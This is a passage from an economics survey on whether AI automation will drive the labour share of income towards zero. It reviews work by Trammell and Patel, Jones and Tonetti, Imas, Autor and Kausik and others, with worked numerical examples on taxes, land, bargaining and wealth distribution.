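The most discussed version of the argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and Philip Trammell, who also co-wrote the survey. It takes up Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital accumulation corrected itself. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, the return on hammers falls and wages rise. But if robots can replace the workers, they argue, this correction stops and nearly all income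 eventually goes to the owners of robots.

A note added in January 2026 defines full automation as a state in which machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work in that state and be well paid.

The essay's other claim is about inequality. A zero labour share would not be enough to cause it, because incomes would be equal if everyone owned the same number of robots. But Trammell and Patel point out that ownership is far from equal. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for holdings of public shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

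They expect the gap to widen further because the fastest-growing firms are often open only to large private investors. The fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is bringing in equipment that makes their workers more productive.

#### Can machines replace people completely?

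In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) argues that a labour share of zero requires either perfect substitution or capital that grows without limit, while a share of 30 per cent requires much weaker assumptions.

Albrecht is right that easier substitution alone doesn't take the labour share to zero, but wrong that perfect substitution would make labour worthless however little capital existed. In Restrepo's formula, people and machines are perfect substitutes at the margin, and a worker still earns what the compute needed to replace her would cost. With little compute, most of the income goes to people. The share reaches zero only if compute keeps growing, so Albrecht's two routes to zero are the same.

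Another reply is that customers won't always want machines to do everything, even if machines become able to. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas expects spending to move to a "relational sector", where part of a service's value is that a person provides it. Machines by definition can't do this work, and if customers want enough of it, people will still have something scarce to sell.

#### Would the return on machines fall too far?

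Trammell and Patel's critics can also draw on an older objection to Piketty. Rognlie (2014) argued in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* that accumulating capital would reduce its return, and that the proportional fall is larger when the return is measured after depreciation. Suppose a machine brings in 15 a year and loses 10 in value. If extra machines reduce its earnings by 10%, to 13.5, the owner's net income falls by 30%, from 5 to 3.5.

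Owners stop adding machines when the next one would no longer earn enough to cover wear, obsolescence and the return that savers require. The labour share can reach zero only if a machine's earnings stay above that threshold for ever. Albrecht thinks AI makes the threshold unusually high, because each new generation of chips makes the last one less valuable. If equipment loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a machine has to earn 33 per cent of its price a year.

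The grain economy starts with 100 workers and 50 machines, and each machine earns 8 tonnes of grain. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 1.5, a machine's earnings fall as owners add more machines, but never below 1.28 tonnes.

| Price of a machine, in tonnes | Yearly cost of owning it | What it must earn, in tonnes | Machines when investment stops | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
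| 40 | 14% of price | 5.6 | 130 | 52% |
| 8 | 33% of price | 2.6 | About 2,000 | 30% |
| 8 | 14% of price | 1.1 | Investment never stops | Falls towards zero |

In the second row, capital takes most but not all of income. Albrecht says Trammell and Patel skip over this outcome. The economy could stay in this state for a long time.

Obsolescence is a weaker barrier than he suggests. Old chips lose value quickly because new ones do more for the same money, so high depreciation and falling prices come together. In the table, a machine that loses value faster but costs a fifth as much has to earn less than half as many tonnes. If prices kept falling, owners would never stop investing once a machine cost less than 3.9 tonnes, even at a yearly cost of 33 per cent. If progress stopped, so would obsolescence, and the yearly cost would fall back towards 14 per cent. Either way, the outcome depends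 mainly on whether the elasticity stays above one and how cheap machines get.

#### Competition

Competition between AI companies would lower their markups, but it wouldn't protect the labour share, because Restrepo's result already assumes perfect competition. The share falls in that result because the same work earns the same price whether people or machines do it, and the number of machines keeps growing.

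In Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026), the economist Garett Jones offers a more extreme thought experiment. If machines become abundant enough, they might have no price, like air, and the capital share would go to zero. He means this as a test of the theory, not a forecast. For it to happen, people would have to run out of things they wanted machines to produce. In Restrepo's formula they never do, because another unit of compute always adds the same amount to output.

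#### Taxes

Trammell and Patel propose a highly progressive tax on capital. They want it to be global, because owners can build their next robot factory in a country that doesn't tax it. They concede that the tax would slow growth.

Albrecht objects that workers would bear the cost even if every country joined in, because savers could respond by saving less. In the first row of the table, each machine has to earn 5.6 tonnes. If the government takes a quarter of the owner's return after wear, a machine has to earn 6.1 tonnes, because savers still want their 4 per cent. Owners then keep about 100 machines instead of 130. Total pay falls from 793 tonnes to 732, a loss of 61, while the tax raises only 54. Workers would end up worse off even if they received all the revenue.

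This is a good argument against heavy capital taxes while machines still make workers more productive, but it gets weaker as the economy approaches Restrepo's end state. In that state, the wage depends on how much compute it takes to replace a person, not on how much compute exists, so a tax that slows investment makes the economy smaller than it would otherwise be but doesn't lower wages.

Another option is to tax consumption. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports economist Tom Holden's argument that unequal consumption matters more than unequal wealth, and that taxing capital hurts investment when capital is the only input. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat consumption tax, with proceeds shared equally, wouldn't discourage saving. But it would still let ownership concentrate, and they worry that ownership brings political power.

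Mowshowitz thinks the essay's conclusions follow from its premises. He disputes premises he thinks Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people will still own most capital, control the machines and enforce property rights. If those premises are false, the labour share could still fall to zero, but the income might not go to human owners.

### If land, energy or minerals stay scarce

Robots need metals, electricity and land. If owners can keep adding machines but not land, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between land and the combined work of people and machines.

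Suppose people do all the work at first, and landowners receive 5 per cent of income. Machines that can replace people then raise the total amount of work tenfold or a hundredfold, while the number of people stays the same.

| Total work, compared with people alone | Elasticity between land and work | Land | People | Machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
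| 100 | 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 34% | 7% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.2% | 16% |

Labour's share falls towards zero whether the elasticity is one or 0.5. At one, landowners keep a constant 5 per cent and machine owners take almost all the rest. Trammell and Korinek use this case to estimate that full automation could raise the capital share from 33 to 95 per cent. At 0.5, machine owners' share rises at first and then falls as landowners' share grows, because an extra machine adds little without more land.

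Restrepo's guarantee about pay also fails here. At an elasticity of 0.5, total pay falls by more than half by the time work has grown tenfold. Restrepo points out that the guarantee still holds for workers and landowners together, so a worker who owns no land can lose. Korinek and Suh similarly find that scarce resources can lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages.

Natural resources currently receive less than 5 per cent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise in that share. The world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Energy is hard to replace in the short run, as the oil crises showed, but estimates suggest it becomes easier to replace when firms have longer to adjust. AI might also help to find more energy and minerals, as Restrepo expects. The resource limit therefore looks distant, though physical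 limits would eventually constrain growth however capable AI became.

Other scarce things could have the same effect as land. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, and goods that only one firm can sell because of a patent or trade secret. Their owners might take a growing share of income as machine-made goods became plentiful.

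A land tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land, so it would avoid the losses that Albrecht fears from a tax on machines. But Trammell and Patel note that such a tax can't raise more than the land earns, which limits it to about 5 per cent of income as long as resources stay cheap. In the table's last row, landowners receive 84 per cent of income, so a land tax could reach most of it.

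## What could keep the labour share up?

The labour share would hold up if people kept some tasks that are essential to the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti find that this has happened in the United States since 1950, and they use that record to simulate the next two centuries. Workers might also keep a share because customers will pay extra for work done by a person, or because laws and bargaining direct more income to workers.

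### What the record since 1950 implies

In Jones and Tonetti's task model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine goes on improving faster than the worker would have. Productivity growth therefore has two parts:

productivity growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' lead

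Machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people, in percentage points a year. Its effect is proportional to the capital share, because only the tasks that machines do benefit from it.

Nobody observes the lead directly, so Jones and Tonetti work it out from labour's productivity, which rose by 2.3 per cent a year in private business. Labour's productivity also rises when people have fewer tasks to do. If machines take over one task in ten, the same workers can put more time into the other nine, which limit output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, each 1 per cent of human tasks that machines take over raises labour's productivity by about 1.4 per cent. Machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which added 2.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth, slightly more than the whole rise.

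That leaves baseline growth at about −0.1 per cent a year. Overall productivity grew by 1.2 per cent, so machines' lead must account for the other 1.3 points. Dividing by the average capital share of 0.35 gives a lead of at least about 3.6 points a year.

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that firms gave machines no new tasks after 1950, but that the machines still improved as they actually did. By 2023 the capital share would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42 per cent, so workers would have received nearly all income. But total income would have been much smaller, because the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. Productivity would have risen by about 12 per cent over the period, instead of more than doubling.

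| Assumption | Machines' minimum lead, points a year | Productivity growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between tasks of 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 (their choice) | 3.6 | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | Not calculated |

A loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying, because the speed of automation comes only from ChatGPT's estimates of what part of each task machines did in each decade. If those estimates overstate the pace by a factor of two, almost nothing remains of machines' lead. The January 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti opened with a warning that ChatGPT's estimates were the "weak link" in the results and that the numbers would probably change. The minimum lead across industries fell from 5 points in that version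 to 3 in the March version, partly because the March version uses a lower elasticity between tasks.

### Three simulated futures

In the simulations, the economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which improves machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks, output grows, and the research budget grows with it. The three futures differ only in how good machines eventually become at the hardest tasks.

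| | Tasks left to people | Capital share | Growth in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | None, after a finite time | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| Baseline | Fewer and fewer, but never none | Stays a little under 40% | Keeps rising for a very long time |
| Incomplete automation | 3% for ever | Falls to zero | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

People who do 3 per cent of the tasks end up with all the income because the other 97 per cent become almost free. In the earlier example with ten tasks, machines that did nine of them at a hundredth of the human cost earned 47 per cent of income. At a ten-thousandth of the cost, they would earn 8 per cent. In the baseline, machines gain as much income from new tasks as they lose through falling prices.

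Jones and Tonetti do not say which future is most likely. They picked the 3 per cent to illustrate a possibility, and the steady share in the baseline comes from the formula they chose for how machines' ability declines on the hardest tasks. They fitted that formula to the years since 1950, but the same history is compatible with a labour share that ends at zero, at 100 per cent or near where it started.

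The growth paths hardly differ for about 75 years. In the newest figures, from slides Jones presented in May 2026, income per person is 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 15 per cent above it by 2060. The corresponding figures were 4 and 19 per cent in the January version, and 3 and 13 per cent in the March version. With full automation, income becomes infinite in theory, but only after about two centuries, according to a summary of a February talk by Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*.

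The slow pace is more sensitive to small changes in the assumptions than these figures suggest. In the March baseline, 1 per cent more output funds research that eventually raises output by a further 0.95 per cent. Because that is below 1 per cent, growth levels off, though at 19 per cent a year; above 1 per cent, it would explode. By Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth would explode if machines took over 1.8 per cent of human tasks a year instead of 1.7, and ChatGPT's estimates are nowhere near that precise.

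In another simulation, every machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry, where the lead is 9.5 points. In the May figures, income is 3.2 times its trend by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already above 4 per cent a year, about twice the usual American rate.

#### If AI did all the thinking for nothing

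Weak links limit what even free AI could add. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports one of his calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that made up half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent. Jones and Tonetti give the rule behind such figures:

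new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ share of income going to the other tasks)^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

With half of income going to the other tasks, an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives the 19 per cent rise in GDP. An elasticity of 0.5 would double GDP, so the modest gain depends on tasks being very hard to swap for one another.

Weak links prevent the labour share from vanishing, but it would still drop, possibly by a very large amount, even if growth stayed modest. Jones and Tonetti assume in their version that labour earns two-thirds of GDP and that half of this pays for cognitive work. If that work became free, other workers and capital would split the remaining income equally, and the labour share would fall from 67 to 50 per cent. It would fall further if office workers moved into the remaining human tasks, because the price of those tasks would fall by a larger percentage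 than their quantity rose.

### Would general AI remove the weak links sooner?

The simulations extrapolate from a history in which each machine did one kind of job. The blogger who writes Bayesian Investor argues that this history is a poor guide to AI, because what a general-purpose system learns on one task carries over to others. He expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Growth in the fastest of Jones's scenarios is 13 per cent.

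Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. The blogger thinks AI will outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. He accepts that something will always limit output, but expects it to be something like energy rather than labour. In that case weak links would still slow growth but would not keep the labour share up.

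Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks by the same proportion, whereas real firms would aim research at the bottlenecks. This matters for the labour share because the more people earn for the last human tasks, the more a company gains by automating them. Coey also suggests counting AI agents as a separate input, digital labour, which could grow much faster than the population. That would relieve the shortage of human workers, but the agents' owners would receive the income.

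One of his suggestions points the other way. In the model, a person or a machine does each task alone, but people often work with AI on the same task. If people do the bottleneck tasks with AI, better AI makes those people more productive.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research and development, describes a recent model in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

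The case for slow change is that firms have taken a long time to adopt machines that already worked. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the American defence research agency DARPA held races for them. Imas says on Patel's podcast that telephone exchanges took from about 1920 to 1940 to replace their operators, although the technology existed at the start. But these were specialised machines that firms had to install one at a time. A general system that people already use could spread faster.

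Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so the data cannot settle the question. The most useful new figure would be the fraction of human tasks that machines have taken over each year since then. Machines would take over half of today's human tasks in about 40 years at a rate of 1.7 per cent a year, or in seven years at 10 per cent. Measuring the rate requires recording what workers do, and Imas complains that the main American database of job tasks is poor and rarely updated.

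Progress on cognitive tasks has been fast enough to make it doubtful that office work will be automated at only the historical pace. The blogger's case for rapid automation of physical work is weaker, because he extrapolates from cognitive benchmarks and a few robot-learning results. Robots that do paid repair or care work in unfamiliar buildings, for less than a worker costs, would be strong evidence for him. If such robots were still only demonstrations in the 2030s, Jones and Tonetti's slower path would look more likely.

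Patel says that Nvidia's H100 chip costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips have since come out. Previously, income per chip fell as computing power grew. A lasting reversal would suggest that firms are finding new uses for compute faster than they can build it, but a temporary shortage would also raise rents.

### Work that customers want a person to do

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, uses the term "relational sector" for work that is valued because a person does it. He includes care, teaching, therapy, art and luxury goods. Parts of ordinary jobs also belong there. For example, a machine could read the scans and fill in the insurance forms while the patient still pays for a doctor to explain the diagnosis.

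His argument that spending will move to this sector starts from farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. Food became cheap, and people spent the money they saved on other things. Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri estimated that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices about a quarter. If people want more human attention as they get richer, they will shift their spending towards it as AI makes everything else cheap.

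The size of the effect depends on how fast spending on human services grows with income. Suppose these services make up 10 per cent of consumption today.

| Rise in spending on human services for each 1% rise in income | Their share when incomes are 10 times higher | When incomes are 100 times higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9% | 8% | 6% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.3% | 20% | 40% |

If machines did everything else, these shares would be an upper limit on labour's part of consumption. The labour share of income would be lower, because income also pays for investment. Patel points out that only people care whether a person serves the coffee, so this preference would not create work for people when automated factories buy from each other. If half of output went into building more machines, the 40 per cent in the table would become a labour share of 20 per cent.

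Imas has evidence that the first column is above one. In the 2022 American survey of household spending, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

But many services need a lot of labour today only because nobody has built a good enough machine. A restaurant customer may want a human waiter but not care whether a human cooks. The survey cannot separate work that customers want people to do from work that machines can't yet do well enough, so it probably overstates the demand for people.

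Experiments test the motive more directly. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay about twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not have it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of an AI-made one by 21 per cent. People seem to regard anything AI makes as easy to copy. Bids for a single print don't show whether people would spend a growing share of their income on human work as they became richer.

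Trammell replied on Patel's podcast that people keep inventing new things for machines to make. A medieval Mongolian economist who foresaw great wealth might have reasoned that people can use only so much yoghurt and so many horses and yurts, so they would end up spending all their money on singers. Instead, people bought goods that nobody in the Middle Ages could have imagined, and the share of spending on singers stayed negligible. Trammell expects the same to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

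In his essay, Imas holds that demand for human work will stop the labour share from shrinking to zero, though it may well fall. On the podcast he concedes that it would still go to zero, even if people had all the human services they want, if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and human services did not diversify at the same pace. He proposes surveys that offer customers the same service with and without a person at a given step and measure the difference in what they would pay. His argument is mainly about rich countries. A poor country that lives by exporting standard goods could lose that income long before its own people could afford to spend much on human services.

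### Competition, bargaining, taxes and ownership

Institutions can change the split of income even if technology stays the same. The usual example is competition among AI developers, but competition has to reach every stage of supply. If firms pass a chipmaker's markup on to their customers, it lowers the labour share just as a developer's markup would. A speaker quoted in Aussienomics' *The most important conversation in economics we risk getting wrong* warns that if developers competed away their own profits, the chipmaker Nvidia could quadruple its prices and "extract all of GDP". This is exaggerated, because firms would stop buying AI once it cost more than the next best way of doing the work.

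#### Bargaining

Weaker bargaining helped to lower the labour share in Europe before 2000, but stronger bargaining over wages would raise it only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital stays below one. Suppose a union in the grain economy, where the labour share is 60 per cent, raises wages by 10 per cent relative to the rent on machines. If the elasticity is 0.5, the labour share rises to about 61 per cent. If AI has pushed the elasticity up to 1.5, the share falls to about 59 per cent, because firms replace enough workers with machines to outweigh the higher wages.

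Unions could bargain over profits instead. The firm with value added of 600 made 140 of profit beyond what its equipment had to earn. If staff won a quarter of that as a bonus, the labour share would rise from 60 to 66 per cent, and because the bonus would not depend on hours worked, the firm would have less reason to cut jobs. This works only where firms make such profits, and strong competition removes them. Policies that strengthen competition therefore partly work against policies that share profits, and the better choice depends on whether customers or staff would otherwise lose more.

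#### Taxes

Taxes on pay encourage automation. If a worker costs a firm $40,000 plus $5,000 in payroll tax, and an untaxed machine can do the job for $43,000, the firm buys the machine even though it uses more resources than the worker. Cutting the payroll tax would save the job. It could also reduce other workers' contribution to the published labour share, because statisticians count the employer's payroll tax as part of pay.

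A tax on machines raises the labour share only if it leaves more tasks to people. Suppose machines do five of ten equally important tasks at the same cost as people, so labour earns 50 per cent of income, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If a 20 per cent tax on machines moves one task back to people, labour's share rises to 58 per cent. If no task moves back, firms pay more for machine work they can't do without, and labour's share falls to 48 per cent. Such a tax could therefore protect jobs that machines do only slightly more cheaply than people, but once machines are far cheaper it mainly raises revenue. Jones raises the idea of taxing AI chips, but to pay for safety research.

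Governments can also leave the labour share alone and redistribute income afterwards. Jones notes that if AI changes everything, there will be an enormous amount to share out. Patel raises a harder case, in which AI replaces many workers but saves firms very little, leaving hardly any gain to compensate them with. Trammell thinks this is unlikely, because technology good enough to replace that many people would probably also make output grow fast. Imas worries more about a slow loss of good jobs, because governments respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment but may hardly respond to a gradual decline.

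#### Employee ownership

Employee ownership can raise workers' incomes without changing the labour share, because dividends count as capital income. If the staff of the firm with value added of 600 owned a third of it, they would receive 60 of the 180 that goes to owners on top of their 360 of pay. Their total income would be 70 per cent of value added, but the labour share would still be 60 per cent. The benefit goes only to people who have a job at a profitable firm. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI would have few employees left to own it, and the people it dismissed would gain only if they had kept their shares or if ownership extended to the whole public.

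## If the labour share falls, do wages fall too?

Wages need not fall when the labour share does, because the average wage also depends on how much each worker produces:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If the labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent and output per worker stays the same, wages fall by a sixth. If output per worker instead grows by 20 per cent, wages stay level, and if it grows by 50 per cent, they rise by 25 per cent.

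The American labour share fell in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but average pay rose a little. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent, and hourly pay grew by 0.7 per cent after consumer price inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The gap between those figures only approximates the fall in the labour share, which depends on producers' prices rather than consumer prices.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't show whether a technology that lowers the labour share also raises output by enough to make up for it.

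### Is there a labour share that maximises wages?

Autor and Kausik compare technologies that use the same amount of capital per worker but pay workers different shares of output. If the share is zero, the wage is zero. If it is 100 per cent, workers receive all the output, but they may produce little because machines do almost nothing. In between, there may be a share at which the wage is highest. At that share, a technology that cuts the labour share by 1 per cent raises output by 1 per cent. When the labour share is above that level, more automation raises output by more than enough to make up for the smaller share, so wages rise.

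Their theorem is that this wage-maximising share depends only on capital per worker, provided that markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. With constant returns, output per worker depends only on the technology and capital per worker, so once we have picked the best technology, only capital per worker remains. The theorem doesn't show whether any actual economy is above or below its wage-maximising share.

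They used data on the United States from 1954 to 2019 and on eleven other industrialised countries from 1995 to about 2021. They fitted a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, and concluded that the labour share in all twelve countries was above the level that would maximise wages. A 1 per cent fall in the American share (for example, from 60 per cent to 59.4 per cent) would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The effect was smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. They attribute about 16 per cent of American real wage growth over the period to the falling labour share. In the other countries the share rose slightly, and they estimate that this held wage growth back by about 6 per cent.

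#### A change of units reverses the result

Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour. When the elasticity of substitution is one, it simplifies to:

effect on wages of a 1 per cent rise in the labour share = 1 − labour share × ln(capital per hour)

A logarithm is positive for numbers above one and negative for numbers below one, so the answer depends on the unit in which we count capital. In 2019 the American capital stock was worth $75.6 trillion, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for United States*, from the St. Louis Fed's data service. FRED's *Hours worked by full-time and part-time employees* puts hours at 257 billion, which makes $294 of capital per hour. The labour share was 59.2 per cent in FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, the series that Autor and Kausik used. Their full formula, with their estimated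 elasticity of 0.92, then gives these results:

| Unit | US capital per unit of labour, 2019 | Change in wages if the labour share falls by 1 per cent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars per hour | 294 | +2.5% |
| Thousands of dollars per hour | 0.294 | −1.7% |
| Dollars per year of 2,000 hours | 587,000 | +7.7% |

All three rows describe the same economy. Estimating the elasticity again in thousands of dollars would restore the positive sign only if the estimate came out below about 0.05.

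The problem is that the formula holds the productivity term constant. Output per hour is that term multiplied by capital per hour raised to a power, which is roughly the capital share. Moving the power from 0.40 to 0.41 multiplies output by 1.06 if capital per hour is 294, and by 0.99 if it is 0.294. The productivity term would have to change to compensate.

Economists who work with these functions know about this problem. *Getting Normalization Right* (Cantore and Levine, 2011) shows that the "share" parameters are not really shares and can't be estimated without stating the units. *The Choice of CES Production Techniques and Balanced Growth* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2011) lets firms choose the share parameter and requires that their choice not depend on the units. Only one family of formulas meets that requirement, and in it firms settle in the long run on a labour share that doesn't depend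 on how much capital they have. Autor and Kausik did convert yen, kroner, kronor and pounds to euros, which puts the countries' figures in the same unit but doesn't make euros per hour the right one.

The theorem still holds, since it allows any well-defined set of technologies, but the estimates for the twelve countries and the 16 per cent figure do not.

Their conclusion about American history may still be right. The labour share in their series fell from 63.7 per cent in 1954 to 59.2 in 2019. For workers to gain overall, the technologies that lowered it had to raise output per hour by about 7.6 per cent over those 65 years, or 0.1 per cent a year. Output per hour in nonfarm business has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. If automation produced a tenth of that growth, it raised the average wage, and Jones and Tonetti attribute far more to it. Since 2000, the labour share in the main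 US series has fallen from 63.9 to 52.7 per cent. Offsetting that fall takes about 0.7 per cent a year of extra output, though the starting point was unusually high.

#### When the cause is market power

Autor and Kausik acknowledge that they assume better technology or more capital lowered the labour share. If firms lowered it by using market power instead, wages would fall, because nothing would have raised output.

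In the earlier example of a firm that raises its prices after losing a competitor, the labour share falls from 60 to about 56 per cent while pay stays the same. If every firm did this, workers would pay the higher prices as customers, and their wages would buy about 6 per cent less. So the dispute over how much of the fall in the American labour share came from markups also concerns whether that fall left workers worse off.

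### Two thresholds for AI

The effect of AI is clearer if we add more of it to an economy and track the labour share and the wage separately. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Wabenga Yango, 2026) does this in a model with three inputs. Firms combine labour and AI capital with some elasticity of substitution, then combine their joint output with physical capital, which always receives 33 per cent of what firms spend on inputs. The results depend only on shares and on the elasticity between labour and AI, so a change of units doesn't affect them.

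More AI raises output per hour, which pushes the wage up, but it also takes over part of labour's share, which pushes the wage down. The table gives the effect of 10 per cent more AI capital, with hours and physical capital unchanged. The row with an elasticity of 2 is Wabenga Yango's own case, and the other rows apply his formulas with the same starting shares.

| Elasticity between labour and AI | Output per hour | Labour share | Wage |
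| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +1.4% | +2.1% | +3.4% |
| 1 | +1.4% | 0 | +1.4% |
| 2 | +1.4% | −1.0% | +0.35% |
| 3.03 | +1.4% | −1.4% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.4% | −1.6% | −0.3% |

The labour share falls when the elasticity is above one, but wages fall only when it is above 3.03, which is one divided by physical capital's share of 0.33. Between one and 3.03, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

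The second threshold exists because physical capital is scarce. When AI does much the same work as people, it also competes with them for the same buildings and equipment. If physical capital received half of spending, the threshold would be 2, and if production needed no physical capital, more AI would never lower the wage. The threshold applies only in the short run. If owners add buildings and equipment until the return on them returns to its original level, the formula gives a higher wage at any finite elasticity. But better AI may at first draw investment away from other equipment, as it does in Wabenga Yango's simulation, where the wage still rises at an elasticity of 2.

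These effects are larger than they would be in today's economy because AI capital starts with about 14 per cent of spending on inputs, but the thresholds don't depend on that figure. The elasticity is harder to establish. Wabenga Yango considers an elasticity of three implausibly high because estimates for capital and labour are mostly below one, but he also notes that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce. Whitfill and Wu's figure of 2.6 for compute and AI researchers would fall between the thresholds, and their alternative figure of zero would be below both. If machines eventually do everything, the wage depends on what it costs to replace a person, as in Restrepo's model.

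### An average can rise while most people lose

Everything so far concerns the average wage, which can rise while most workers' wages fall. Suppose that 80 of the grain economy's 100 workers earn 5 tonnes each and the other 20 earn 10, so total pay is 600 tonnes out of a harvest of 1,000. Automation then raises the harvest to 1,320 tonnes. The 20 higher-paid workers now earn 15 tonnes each, and the other 80 earn 4.5. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 50 per cent and the average wage has risen by 10 per cent, but 80 of the 100 workers earn less than before.

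Some models predict this kind of split. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), firms automate because it benefits them and their high-skilled staff, while low-skilled workers earn less than they would without it. The economy also ends up with a fifth less capital. That scenario combines several pessimistic assumptions, including that automation makes equipment wear out faster.

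### Who receives the capital share

The same person can receive both labour and capital income, as a nurse with a pension fund and a chief executive both do. How much a falling labour share widens the gap between rich and poor depends on who owns the capital.

In the United States, the poorer half of households hold less than 3 per cent of wealth, the top 10 per cent hold 59 per cent and the top 0.1 per cent hold 15 per cent, according to figures cited by Barr. The table combines these figures with an assumed division of pay, and assumes that each group receives capital income in proportion to its wealth. It uses the labour share net of depreciation, because no one receives depreciation as income.

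| Group | Share of pay (assumed) | Share of wealth | Share of all income, labour share 60% | Share of all income, labour share 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottom half | 20% | 3% | 13.2% | 11.5% |
| Next 40 per cent | 50% | 38% | 45.2% | 44.0% |
| Top tenth | 30% | 59% | 41.6% | 44.5% |

Each group gains or loses according to the difference between its share of wealth and its share of pay. Total income would have to grow by about 15 per cent for the bottom half to be no worse off. The table probably understates the effect of AI profits, because company shares are more concentrated than wealth as a whole. It also leaves out the returns that owners reinvest.

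How pay is distributed matters at least as much as the labour share. Labour income is the largest component of income, as Barr points out. If the top tenth's share of pay rose from 30 to 35 per cent with the labour share unchanged, their share of all income would rise by 3 points, as much as they gain in the table from a 10-point fall in the labour share.

A lower labour share can narrow some income gaps. If the whole 10-point fall came out of the top tenth's salaries, their share of income would drop from 41.6 to 37.5 per cent, and the bottom half's would rise slightly. AI could plausibly have this effect, since Barr cites measures by which better-paid workers are more exposed to it, and an experiment in which it helped the weakest performers most. But exposure may raise pay instead. People who live mainly from their assets would gain either way, so the gap at the very top would widen.

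### Pensions, public funds and wider ownership

Pensions already give many workers part of the capital share. The employer's contribution counts as pay in the year it is made, and the returns on it count as capital income for decades afterwards. A shift from wages to profits therefore moves some income from people at work to people who have retired. It does little for someone who never had a job with a pension, or for a young worker who can't find a job.

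A public fund reaches those people too. Autor and Kausik contrast Norway, which invests its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens, with mineral-rich countries where a few people control the income. If a fund in the table's economy paid everyone the same dividend, it would need to hold about 36 per cent of all capital to prevent a fall in the labour share from reducing the bottom half's share of income, and about 59 per cent to prevent the fall from raising the top tenth's share.

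Autor and Kausik's best case is that higher wages let workers buy shares for themselves. But the people whose wages fell need income from shares most and have nothing extra to invest. A worker on $60,000 who loses a tenth of her pay would need $120,000 in assets earning 5 per cent to replace it. Also, once investors expect large profits from AI, share prices include them, so a worker who buys then gets an ordinary return. A public fund that buys shares at market prices has the same problem. But Norway did not have to buy a stake in the oil that financed its fund, because the state already had a claim on it.

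## Is a rising capital share a good warning of an AI transformation?

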